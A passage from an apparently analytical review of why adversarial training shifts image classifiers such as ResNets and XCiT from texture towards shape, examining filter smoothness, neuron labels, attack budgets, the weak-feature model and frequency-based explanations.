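They first compared the filters themselves, using total variation to measure how abruptly neighbouring weights change. In its simplest form, for a filter with weights $w_{i,j}$, it is

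$$\mathrm{TV}(w) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |w_{i+1,j} - w_{i,j}| + |w_{i,j+1} - w_{i,j}| \right)$$

A row of weights 1, 2, 3, 4 has a total variation of 3, but reordering it as 1, 4, 2, 3 raises the total variation to 6. A filter with low total variation averages over neighbouring pixels, so it responds weakly to noise that changes from one pixel to the next. Halving every weight halves the total variation without changing the pattern, so unless the filters are on a common scale, the measure reflects the size of the weights as well as their smoothness.

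| Architecture | Mean total variation: standard | Mean total variation: adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 |

Adversarial training made the filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother on average but those of ResNet-50 slightly less smooth, although the paper's text describes adversarially trained networks in general as having much smoother filters. In ResNet-50, only early filters became smoother, including those in the first layer, which reads the pixels directly. Yet ResNet-50 had the highest shape bias of the three, so smoother filters throughout the network can't be necessary for the shift towards shape.

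To check whether smooth filters block noise, Chen and colleagues gave standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet clean photographs and copies with mild random noise, then measured the total variation, or roughness, of the channels. In the first layer, noise made most of the standard network's channels rougher, but the roughness of the adversarially trained network's channels hardly changed. This fits AlexNet's large gain on noisy photographs after adversarial training. GoogLeNet's filters also became smoother, but its accuracy on photographs with Gaussian noise fell from 56.36% to 26.56%.

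Chen and colleagues also describe the first-layer filters of adversarially trained networks as less diverse, with many black-and-white edge detectors where the standard network has coloured ones. Later work on other layers found the opposite. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) reports more diverse filters at every depth in robust ImageNet networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 robust networks with standard networks of the same architectures and also found more diverse filters in the robust ones, though the difference was clear on CIFAR-10 and very small on ImageNet. They studied only 3 × 3 filters, and ImageNet networks use larger filters in the first layer, so their results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' first-layer finding. But the filters in the network as a whole can't safely be called "simpler".

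### Labelling individual neurons

To find out what the neurons respond to, Chen and colleagues used a method from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It relies on a large set of images with labels for nearly 1,400 concepts, mostly marked pixel by pixel. The concepts fall into six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The method has four steps:

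1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's response at every location.
2. Find the threshold that the response exceeds at only 0.5% of locations, and mark the image regions above it.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked regions overlap the concept's labelled regions by the total area that the two cover together.
4. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the highest score.

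Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000 and the two share 200, the score is 200/3,800, or about 0.053. The neuron then counts as a detector even though four-fifths of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept.

Chen and colleagues labelled 1,152 channels in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50. After adversarial training, all three architectures had more texture and colour detectors and fewer object detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors increased by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. In GoogLeNet, colour detectors increased by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. Overall, 10% to 15% of the neurons moved from higher-level to lower-level labels, often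 in the later layers, where object detectors normally appear.

The remaining object detectors also changed. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer neurons labelled "dog", 13 fewer for "cat" and 11 fewer for "person", but 40 more for "sky" and 12 more for "ceiling". Chen and colleagues also counted the concepts that each neuron matched with a score of at least 0.01, and found an average of 22.43, against 26.07 in the standard network. Their claim that this leaves strictly less room for adversarial inputs seems too strong, because a count of matching concepts in ordinary images doesn't measure how many altered images could activate the neuron.

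### Removing one channel at a time

A neuron's label describes which image regions it responds to, but the network may use that response for something else. Chen and colleagues therefore set each channel to zero, one at a time, and reran the cue-conflict test. A channel's Shape score is the number of images that the network assigned to the shape's category with the channel intact but not with it set to zero. Its Texture score is the same count for the texture's category.

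One AlexNet neuron is labelled "cobwebbed", a texture. Without it, the network lost 17 texture answers and only three shape answers. The neuron seems to help the network recognise animals by their fur. Another AlexNet neuron, labelled "spiralled", also a texture, had a Shape score of 18 and a Texture score of 22. It responds to circular patterns, including wheels and clocks, and removing it made the network miss clocks it had recognised by shape and bicycles it had recognised by texture. So a neuron with a texture label can also help a network recognise shapes.

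On average, the texture detectors in the standard AlexNet had Texture scores almost twice as high as their Shape scores. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, the two scores were about equal for texture, object and colour detectors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network's neurons are mostly general-purpose detectors of simple features, with no strong preference for shape or texture.

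Comparing these counts directly is misleading, because a network can only lose answers it gave in the first place. The standard AlexNet gave 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers. A channel whose removal destroyed the same fraction of both would therefore have a Texture score 2.8 times its Shape score, more than the observed ratio. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, shape answers outnumbered texture answers by 1.9 to 1, so equal scores mean that removing a channel destroyed a larger fraction of the texture answers. By this measure, the adversarially trained network's texture answers depend more on individual channels than its shape answers do, so its neurons aren't neutral between the two. Removing one channel at a time also underestimates the importance of any feature that several channels detect, because the remaining channels can still detect it.

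### Why a shape-preferring network might have more texture detectors

It seems odd that networks which answer by shape should contain more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. A peculiarity of adversarial training could explain it, but the same pattern appears without any attacks. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on Stylized-ImageNet, with a shape bias of 81.37%. It too had more texture and colour detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs turned it back into a network that followed texture 79.7% of the time, and its object and part detectors increased while its texture detectors decreased. The change in labels thus goes with the change in shape bias in both directions, at least for this architecture. (A later section covers how networks trained on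 stylized images fare under attack.)

Much of the puzzle probably comes from the labels. Network Dissection has no category for lines, corners or outlines, so a neuron that responds to them can only get some other label. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, many of the extra texture detectors are labelled "striped" or "banded". The images that most strongly activate its "striped" neurons show plain edges in the first layer, vertical bars in the second, and grids and zebras in the fifth. A network could easily build an outline from edges and bars. Bau and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch when their method gave the label "chequered" to a neuron that people described as a window detector. In the first layer of one AlexNet, people accepted only 37% of the method's labels as good descriptions, even among neurons whose meaning they had agreed on.

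Conversely, a neuron labeled "object" may be detecting texture. A neuron counts as a dog detector if its response overlaps with dogs, whether it responds to their outline or their fur. In a texture-biased network, many dog detectors may really be fur detectors, and losing 30 of them would then fit a shift away from texture. Nobody has shown this for these particular neurons, but researchers could test it by checking whether they still respond to dogs with the wrong fur.

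The detector counts are also a poor guide to behaviour. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of one AlexNet layer, mixing its neurons together, and noted that the rest of the network could undo the rotation and give exactly the same answers. Yet the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. They also found that training without dropout, a common regularisation method that switches off random neurons, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, as did several kinds of training without human labels. An increase in texture detectors therefore does not by itself show that a network has come to rely more on shape or on texture.

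For these reasons, "shape-based" reasonably describes how the adversarially trained networks answer when shape and texture conflict, but it's hard to defend as a description of how they work inside. About a third of their counted answers still follow texture, compared with 4% for people. Chen and colleagues found no group of neurons devoted to shape, but they were very unlikely to find one with these labels. They suggest adding categories such as single lines and silhouettes to Network Dissection, which would make it possible to look for such neurons.

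## The effect across attack budgets, attack types and transformers

Chen and colleagues trained their networks with one norm and one budget. Their results therefore can't tell us whether stronger attacks in training cause a larger shift towards shape, or whether ℓ∞ attacks cause the same shift as ℓ2 attacks. Three later studies address both questions, but they aren't independent of one another. All three tested networks that Salman and colleagues had released in 2020 with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

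### Rising budgets

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images, including the cue-conflict images. Five of the models were ResNet-50s trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Shape bias rose with every increase in the budget. The paper only plots these scores, but Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, give numerical values for the same networks and for others from the same release.

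| Norm | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.81 | 0.21 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 74.79 | 0.28 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 73.17 | 0.41 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 70.42 | 0.48 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 62.83 | 0.65 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 56.14 | 0.69 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5/255 | 73.74 | 0.37 |
| ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 72.04 | 0.45 |
| ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 69.09 | 0.54 |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 63.87 | 0.62 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 54.53 | 0.72 |

Much of the shift comes from very weak attacks. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about a third of one step on the 256-level scale, yet training at this budget nearly doubles the shape bias and costs less than three points of clean accuracy. Going from 3 to 5 costs almost seven points and adds only 0.04. (Robustness doesn't keep rising with shape bias, as a later section explains.)

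The table has only one network per budget, so it can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50, also trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, scored 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the table's network at that budget.

Some methods designed to make networks rely on shape have a smaller effect than adversarial training. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of stylized and ordinary photographs has a shape bias of about 0.37, lower than adversarial training achieves with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This ranking is surprising if the score measures how much a network uses shape.

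### Comparing the two norms

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, compared ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider layers. The two kinds of budget are not directly comparable, so they paired budgets that led to roughly the same clean accuracy: an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, 1 with 1/255, 3 with 4/255, and 5 with 8/255. They concluded that ℓ∞ training is as effective as ℓ2 training at making convolutional networks rely more on shape.

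The ResNet-50 figures in the table mostly support this. Clean accuracy differs by less than two points within each pair, and in the three stronger pairs shape bias differs by only 0.03, with ℓ2 ahead twice and ℓ∞ once. The gap is larger in the weakest pair (0.28 against 0.37), but an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which gives 0.41, would have matched clean accuracy more closely than the 0.1 used there. But the conclusion depends on how budgets are matched. If they were matched by total perturbation size, an ℓ2 budget of 3 would correspond to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2/255 instead of 4/255, and ℓ2 training would look clearly more effective, with a shape bias of 0.65 against 0.54.

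Shape bias rises as clean accuracy falls under both norms, but low accuracy does not seem to be the cause. A ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, trained with MoCo v3, a method that learns features from unlabelled images, has 68.91% clean accuracy and a shape bias of 0.30. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 has almost the same accuracy (69.09%) but a shape bias of 0.54. Another ResNet-50, trained on images with random noise, has a shape bias of 0.51 at 67.22% clean accuracy, so training can produce a shift of this size without any attacks.

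### More shape answers, as well as fewer texture answers

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper report a single cue-conflict figure for each network: 17.4% for the standard ResNet-50, 44.0% for the one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 43.1% for the one trained at 4/255. These figures must be shape accuracy rather than shape bias, because the same networks have shape biases of 0.21, 0.65 and 0.62. Similarly, the figure for people is 77.6%, but their shape bias is 0.96.

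The denominator differs slightly from the one in the original analysis. The unrounded figure of 43.98% is 563 out of 1,280 images, and no whole number out of 1,200 gives that percentage. The column therefore includes the 80 images without a conflict, which a network can get right by texture alone.

These extra images can't explain the increase. The standard ResNet-50 got 223 of the 1,280 images right, and the ℓ2-trained one got 563. Even if all 80 extra images counted towards the second number and none towards the first, shape answers on the 1,200 real conflict images would have more than doubled, from 223 to 483.

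The shape bias $b$ then gives the number of texture answers:

$$N_{\text{texture}} = N_{\text{shape}} \cdot \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Assuming the shape-bias scores exclude the 80 extra images, as in the original test, the standard network gave at least 520 texture answers and the adversarially trained one at most 310. So texture answers fell by at least 40% while shape answers rose, as in Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50.

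The other convolutional networks changed by similar amounts. ResNet-18 rose from 19.6% to 44.3% with ℓ2 training and 42.3% with ℓ∞ training, and WideResNet-50-2 rose from 18.3% to 43.3% and 44.9%, respectively. WideResNet-50-2 has about seven times as many parameters as ResNet-18, and after adversarial training it is 14 to 16 points more accurate on ordinary photographs, but it is hardly any better at identifying the shape in a cue-conflict image.

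### Transformers

Gavrikov and colleagues also tested the three XCiT transformers from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The smallest, XCiT-S12, reached a shape accuracy of 46.8%, compared with 25.6% for a standard version. The two larger models reached 47.3% and 48.8%, so roughly quadrupling the number of parameters added only two percentage points.

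The standard and adversarially trained XCiT-S12 came from different sources, and other differences in their training may account for part of the 21-point gain. No standard versions of the larger models with the same configuration were available. The transformers' shape bias is unknown because there are no texture counts for them.

Standard XCiT-S12 already finds more shapes than the standard ResNets. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that this might come from cutting the image into patches at the start. ConvMixer, a convolutional network that does the same, also scored relatively high (22.7%). But both networks are more accurate than the ResNets on ordinary photographs, which could explain their scores equally well.

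### Gains and losses on other images

The 17 image sets also show other effects of adversarial training. The figures are percentage accuracy, except in the last row. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%.

| Test | ResNet-50: standard | ResNet-50: ℓ2, 3 | ResNet-50: ℓ∞, 4/255 | XCiT-S12: standard | XCiT-S12: ℓ∞, 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 48.12 | 60.62 | 58.75 | 61.88 | 63.75 | 75.31 |
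| Edge drawings | 23.75 | 25.62 | 25.62 | 37.50 | 31.87 | 87.12 |
| Sketches | 61.25 | 59.38 | 60.50 | 71.12 | 70.75 | 91.62 |
| Stylized | 34.38 | 41.75 | 43.25 | 57.75 | 48.75 | 47.12 |
| Changed contrast | 83.62 | 32.12 | 29.25 | 98.88 | 47.62 | 66.09 |
| Rotation | 73.91 | 63.75 | 64.06 | 81.41 | 70.70 | 84.51 |
| Uniform noise | 37.97 | 26.09 | 26.25 | 55.62 | 40.47 | 55.37 |
| High-pass | 33.67 | 26.17 | 30.70 | 69.84 | 36.95 | 46.43 |
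| Mean of all 17 sets | 54.50 | 53.00 | 53.10 | 68.90 | 60.60 | – |
| Error consistency with people (× 100) | 17.9 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 19.5 | 24.1 | – |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on silhouettes and lowered it on sketches in all seven comparisons between a standard network and its adversarially trained counterpart (two for each ResNet and one for XCiT-S12). On edge drawings, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only about two percentage points, or three of the 160 images. People recognised 87% of these drawings, while the adversarially trained networks recognised only a quarter to a third. Low contrast can't explain this gap, since the lines stand out clearly from the background.

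Adversarial training reduced accuracy most on images with altered contrast, by 44 to 54 points in every pair, which confirms the weakness that Chen and colleagues found on ImageNet-C. The standard ResNet-50 was more accurate than people on these images, but after adversarial training it was less than half as accurate as they were.

Accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points with rotation in every pair, and by 12 to 16 with uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues report that turning the image by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Rotation leaves an object's outline intact, and many textures, such as fur, look similar at any angle. The drop may therefore mean that these networks recognise outlines mainly in their usual orientation.

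All six adversarially trained ResNets were more accurate on stylized images than their standard counterparts, by 3.5 to 10 points, whereas adversarial training made XCiT-S12 nine points less accurate, though still slightly more accurate than people. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the shift towards shape to a change in which spatial frequencies the networks use, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the ResNets and XCiT-S12 had opposite results. XCiT-S12's shape accuracy on the cue-conflict test rose while its accuracy on stylized images fell.

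### Agreement with people on individual images

A network can match people's average accuracy and still fail on completely different images. Error consistency measures whether a network and a person get the same images right and the same images wrong more often than chance predicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = p_h p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

Here $o$ is the share of images that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, $p_h$ for the person and $p_m$ for the model. Suppose both are right 95% of the time but never fail on the same image. Then $o$ is 90% and $e$ is 90.5%, so $\kappa$ is about −0.05. The measure doesn't account for whether they give the same wrong answer.

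Error consistency rose in all seven pairs, by four to seven points on the table's scale, but the uncorrected share $o$ rose in only four pairs. Among the five ResNet-50s in the 2021 study, $\kappa$ was 0.178 for the model trained without attacks and rose to 0.203, 0.224, 0.239 and 0.240 as the attack budget increased.

This gain is less impressive than it looks. The 2021 study also includes the standard ResNet-50 distributed with the software library PyTorch, and its error consistency is 0.208. Two ordinary versions of the same architecture therefore differ by 0.030, nearly half of the gain from adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts error consistency almost perfectly on five of the image sets, including cue-conflict images and silhouettes. Adversarial training raises accuracy on both of these, so the greater agreement with people may partly reflect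 the same shift towards shape.

### Image-text encoders

CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, had the highest error consistency in the 2021 study, at 0.281. Even without adversarial training, CLIP models also have a shape bias close to that of strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50s. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports shape biases of 0.54 for the large ViT-L/14 and 0.63 for the smaller ViT-B/32, both trained on the same data.

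This bias weakens when CLIP models receive further training on ImageNet. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) adds that the bias persists if the further training is contrastive, with the model still learning to match images with text. A move towards texture therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the ImageNet photographs.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two methods for training such encoders against attacks. TeCoA alters each image, within an ℓ∞ budget, so that it matches its own class's text less well than the texts for other classes, then trains the image encoder to restore the match. FARE is meant to make the encoder robust while keeping its outputs close to those of the original CLIP. One would expect FARE to preserve most of CLIP's shape bias, but there appear to be no published cue-conflict scores for encoders trained by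 either method. The XCiT results from 2023 still seem to be the main evidence on shape bias in adversarially trained transformers of any kind.

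## Why training on attacks might move a network from texture to shape

Adversarial training rewards a network for classifying an image the same way after an attacker changes it slightly. The training does not refer to shape, so an explanation of the shift has to show why small changes damage texture more than shape. One possibility is that texture consists of many faint clues that an attacker can reverse all at once. Another is that attacks mainly alter fine detail, so training on them pushes a network towards the coarse structure of the image. These explanations are easy to confuse because faint clues are often also fine details.

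### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple mathematical model to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. It has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input consists of one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

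The strong feature usually matches the correct class. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta y$, which is shifted very slightly towards the correct class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$, and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature gives the correct class only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is correct 99.87% of the time, and a classifier trained to maximize accuracy will use it instead of the strong feature.

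An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature towards the wrong class, shifting its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the average then falls to 0.13%. The same attack can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is still right 95% of the time.

In this model, no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered inputs without losing accuracy under attack. To do so, it has to follow the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. But the attack reverses the weak features, which makes the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right look exactly like those cases. Each percentage point gained on unaltered inputs this way therefore lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points (0.95/0.05 = 19). Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 99% accuracy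 on unaltered inputs can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%, however much training data there is.

They also prove that adversarial training finds the robust solution if the classifier is a support vector machine, which adds up the features with a weight $w_i$ for each. The classifier is right when this weighted sum has the same sign as $y$. The worst attack within a budget $\varepsilon$ shifts every feature in the harmful direction, which changes the sum by

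$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example, a weak feature with weight $w$ contributes $0.03w$ to the correct side on average, and the attacker subtracts $0.06w$. The feature does more harm than good, so training sets its weight to zero. The strong feature contributes $0.9w$ on average and loses the same $0.06w$, so it stays. As a rough rule, a feature helps only if its average contribution exceeds the attack budget.

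A larger budget then rules out more features. If those features are mostly texture, this would fit both the gradual rise in shape bias as the training budget grows and the loss of clean accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper found a strong negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary test photographs across 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. We would expect this if texture is useful but fragile, although the correlation doesn't show that giving up texture causes the loss of accuracy.

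Tsipras and colleagues checked the rule on handwritten 5s and 7s, with a linear classifier that treats each pixel as a feature. After standard training, the classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the class. After adversarial training, it gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Its accuracy under attack was 74.65%, compared with 14.95% for the standard classifier. (The paper gives its clean test accuracy as 70.05%, which can't be right if both figures come from the same images, since an attacker is free to change nothing.)

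They then trained a classifier without any attacks, using only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. In this simple case, removing the weak features was enough to make the classifier robust.

### From weak features to texture

Tsipras and colleagues don't equate weak features with texture, and their model contains no images, so connecting the two requires assumptions about photographs. Fur, for example, is a pattern of slight differences in brightness. One small patch is poor evidence for "cat", but patches from all over the body may together be very good evidence. The network limited to 9 × 9 patches classifies many ImageNet images correctly from such local evidence. The cat's outline often separates regions that differ a lot in brightness or colour, and a change of 4/255 can't erase such a border.

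These assumptions are plausible for many photographs but not all. A zebra's stripes are a very high-contrast texture, and the outline of a white cat on a white sofa is faint. Under the model, adversarial training keeps strong features of either kind, so a network might keep using the stripes and stop using the cat's outline. This could be one reason adversarially trained networks still give many texture answers.

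Another difficulty is that the argument depends on the choice of norm. The calculations above limit the change to each feature, as an ℓ∞ budget does. Under an ℓ2 budget, moving 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each takes a change of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, while reversing the strong feature takes just over 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.1, a classifier that used only the strong feature would always be wrong, while one that averaged the weak features would still be right about 97% of the time. ℓ2 training should therefore favour the weak features in this example, but in real networks ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training increase shape bias by similar amounts.

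This fits the model if the strong feature is larger. A strong feature of size 10 would survive an ℓ2 attack that reversed all the weak ones. An outline that changes many pixels by a large amount may well be that strong, but this is a further assumption about photographs.

### The frequency argument

Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift through spatial frequency. They argue that convolutional networks mostly use texture, which is local and lies in the middle and high frequencies, so an attacker can fool them by slightly altering those frequencies. To withstand such attacks, a network has to become less sensitive to fine detail and rely more on low frequencies. Shape can't be represented without low frequencies, so the network now tends to classify cue-conflict images by shape.

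There is support for the first part of this. According to Gavrikov and Keuper's summary, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on ImageNet networks particularly target high frequencies, as do most common image corruptions. If so, it makes sense for a network to rely on the frequencies that attacks mostly leave alone. Gavrikov and Keuper also cite this paper among several studies in which adversarial training made networks better with low frequencies and worse with high ones. Zhang and Zhu's filter test and the smoother filters in two of Chen and colleagues' three networks also suggest this shift.

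Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured the frequencies in the attacks themselves. They ran PGD on several networks and split the successful perturbations into frequency bands. In every network, the perturbations had little energy at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they added up all the wave patterns at each frequency and an image has more of these at high frequencies. Even random noise would show a rise. Differences between networks are more informative, and the more robust networks in this set had a smaller share of the energy in the highest octave they analysed. (An octave is a doubling of frequency.)

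Gavrikov and colleagues also compared the frequency content of each of the 17 image sets with that of ordinary photographs. They argue that because adversarially perturbed photographs have almost the same frequency content as the originals, training on them can hurt accuracy on images whose frequency content is very different. Cue-conflict images are close to photographs in frequency content, so adversarial training could still improve results on them.

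The results only partly fit this explanation. Edge drawings differ strongly from photographs at high frequencies, yet adversarial training raised accuracy on them in five of seven comparisons, including a rise from 18.12% to 27.50% for ResNet-18 with ℓ2 training. On images with the fine detail removed, where a shift to low frequencies should help most, ℓ2 training raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.98% to 40.31%, and ℓ∞ training lowered it to 38.52%. Zhang and Zhu found a very large gain on such images, so the result seems to depend heavily on the filter or the dataset.

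### Low-frequency performance and shape bias

Gavrikov and Keuper measured both properties on the same networks. For the low-frequency score, they filtered images to keep only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequency range, then divided the network's average accuracy on these images by its clean accuracy. A score of 0.63 means the network keeps 63% of its clean accuracy on average. The score measures how accurate a network remains without fine detail, which isn't quite the same as how much it relies on coarse structure when both are available.

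Across the 48 networks, this score and shape bias have a rank correlation of 0.66. The association is clear, but it accounts for less than half of the variance in the rankings (0.66² ≈ 0.44). Some networks rank very differently on the two measures.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Low-frequency score | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 5 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
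| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Random noise added to images | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Heavy image distortion (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| MoCo v3 (longest training) | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet has the highest shape bias of all 48, but it performs worse than the standard network when fine detail is removed. Gavrikov and Keuper report that this training instead improved performance in the middle frequencies. Training can therefore increase a network's shape bias without making it rely more on low frequencies.

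A high low-frequency score also does not guarantee a strong preference for shape. The network trained on heavily distorted images has the highest low-frequency score in the study, but its shape bias is well below that of the two networks in the table trained on the strongest attacks. Among the ℓ2-trained networks, raising the attack budget from 0.5 to 5 increases shape bias by 0.28 but the low-frequency score by only 0.05. A shift toward low frequencies might explain much of the effect of weak attacks, but to explain the rest, a shift of the same size would need to have a much larger effect on shape bias at larger budgets.

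The standard network's results also make it hard to equate texture with high frequencies. The network follows texture in most of its shape-or-texture decisions, but it kept about 1% of its clean accuracy on images containing only high frequencies. Much of the texture information it uses must therefore depend on lower frequencies too.

### The width of the frequency band

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used a different method called critical band masking. They added noise to one octave of an image's frequencies at a time, instead of removing frequencies, and measured how much noise it took to spoil recognition. If a little noise in a band is enough, the person or network must be sensitive to that band. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on greyscale photographs at 20% of their original contrast, with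 the same 16 categories as in the cue-conflict test. For each person and network, they found the noise level in each of seven bands that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of the curve shows how wide a range of frequencies affects recognition.

For people, the width was one octave, roughly from 28 to 56 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, these patterns repeat every four to eight pixels, which is fairly fine detail. Noise at much lower frequencies hardly affected people. Since people almost always choose shape over texture, this is hard to reconcile with any account that ties shape to low frequencies.

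The networks had bands between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide. Those with narrower bands tended to have more shape bias, which fell by 0.22 on average for each extra octave. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variance in shape bias. When Subramanian and colleagues added the band's centre and the peak sensitivity to noise, the three measures together accounted for 51%.

Adversarial training was an exception to this pattern. It made the networks more shape-biased but also widened the band, moving it further from the human one. A ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1 had the widest band of all. A narrower, more human-like band therefore can't explain why these networks prefer shape. They may still rely more on low frequencies, since a band can widen in that direction, and Subramanian and colleagues consider their findings qualitatively consistent with work showing that robust networks rely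 on low frequencies. But the wider band is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks simply rely less on fine detail.

Low contrast could have distorted the measurement. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise, so a little noise in any band might push their accuracy below 50%, which would look like a wide band. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore repeated the test and divided each network's accuracy by its best accuracy across the test conditions. They also used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and all 1,000 classes.

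In their table, the standard ResNet-50 has a bandwidth of 5.67 octaves, and networks trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 or more have bandwidths of 7.47 to 7.92. The widening therefore remains after the correction, although part of the paper's text describes adversarially trained networks as having the narrowest bands. The exact widths mean little, because the test covers only seven octaves and four levels of noise. Many networks have identical fitted widths.

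### Changing the frequencies directly

All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether a shift in frequency makes a network robust, Shao and colleagues changed the frequencies that networks use and then attacked the networks. They started with networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them somewhat more robust without adversarial training. In the more robust of these networks, more of the attack's energy was in the human band (rank correlation 0.98) and at the lowest frequencies (0.87). If the shift in frequency caused the robustness, producing the shift in other ways should make networks equally robust.

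They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept only one chosen frequency band intact. In the other bands, they scrambled the positions of the wave patterns, which preserves the amount of energy at each frequency but destroys the structure the patterns form together. They trained five networks for each condition.

Training towards low frequencies gave little or no gain in robustness, even though it shifted the networks' frequency use much more than matching the brain did. Training towards the human band made networks less robust, and stronger training towards it reduced robustness further. Combining the human band with the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. Robustness also fell when Shao and colleagues scrambled only the lowest frequencies, so these frequencies do seem to contribute to it.

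Shao and colleagues' explanation is that such training teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not which information to use within them. This is compatible with the weak-feature account, because a low-frequency band can contain both strong and weak features, and a network trained to use that band may still rely on the weak ones. However, the experiment tests only one step in the argument. They did not study adversarially trained networks, and they measured robustness rather than shape bias.

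Another result suggests that the shift towards shape may be shallower than the scores imply. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an adversarially trained network with networks whose training imitates the development of human vision. The adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than these networks. Internally, it grouped images mainly by scene, as the standard network did, whereas the others grouped them by shape. Each network was trained only once, but the result is consistent with both explanations, since neither requires the surviving features to belong to the object. A bright sky or a dark floor is strong and coarse, and Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained AlexNet had gained 40 "sky" neurons.

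### Telling the two explanations apart

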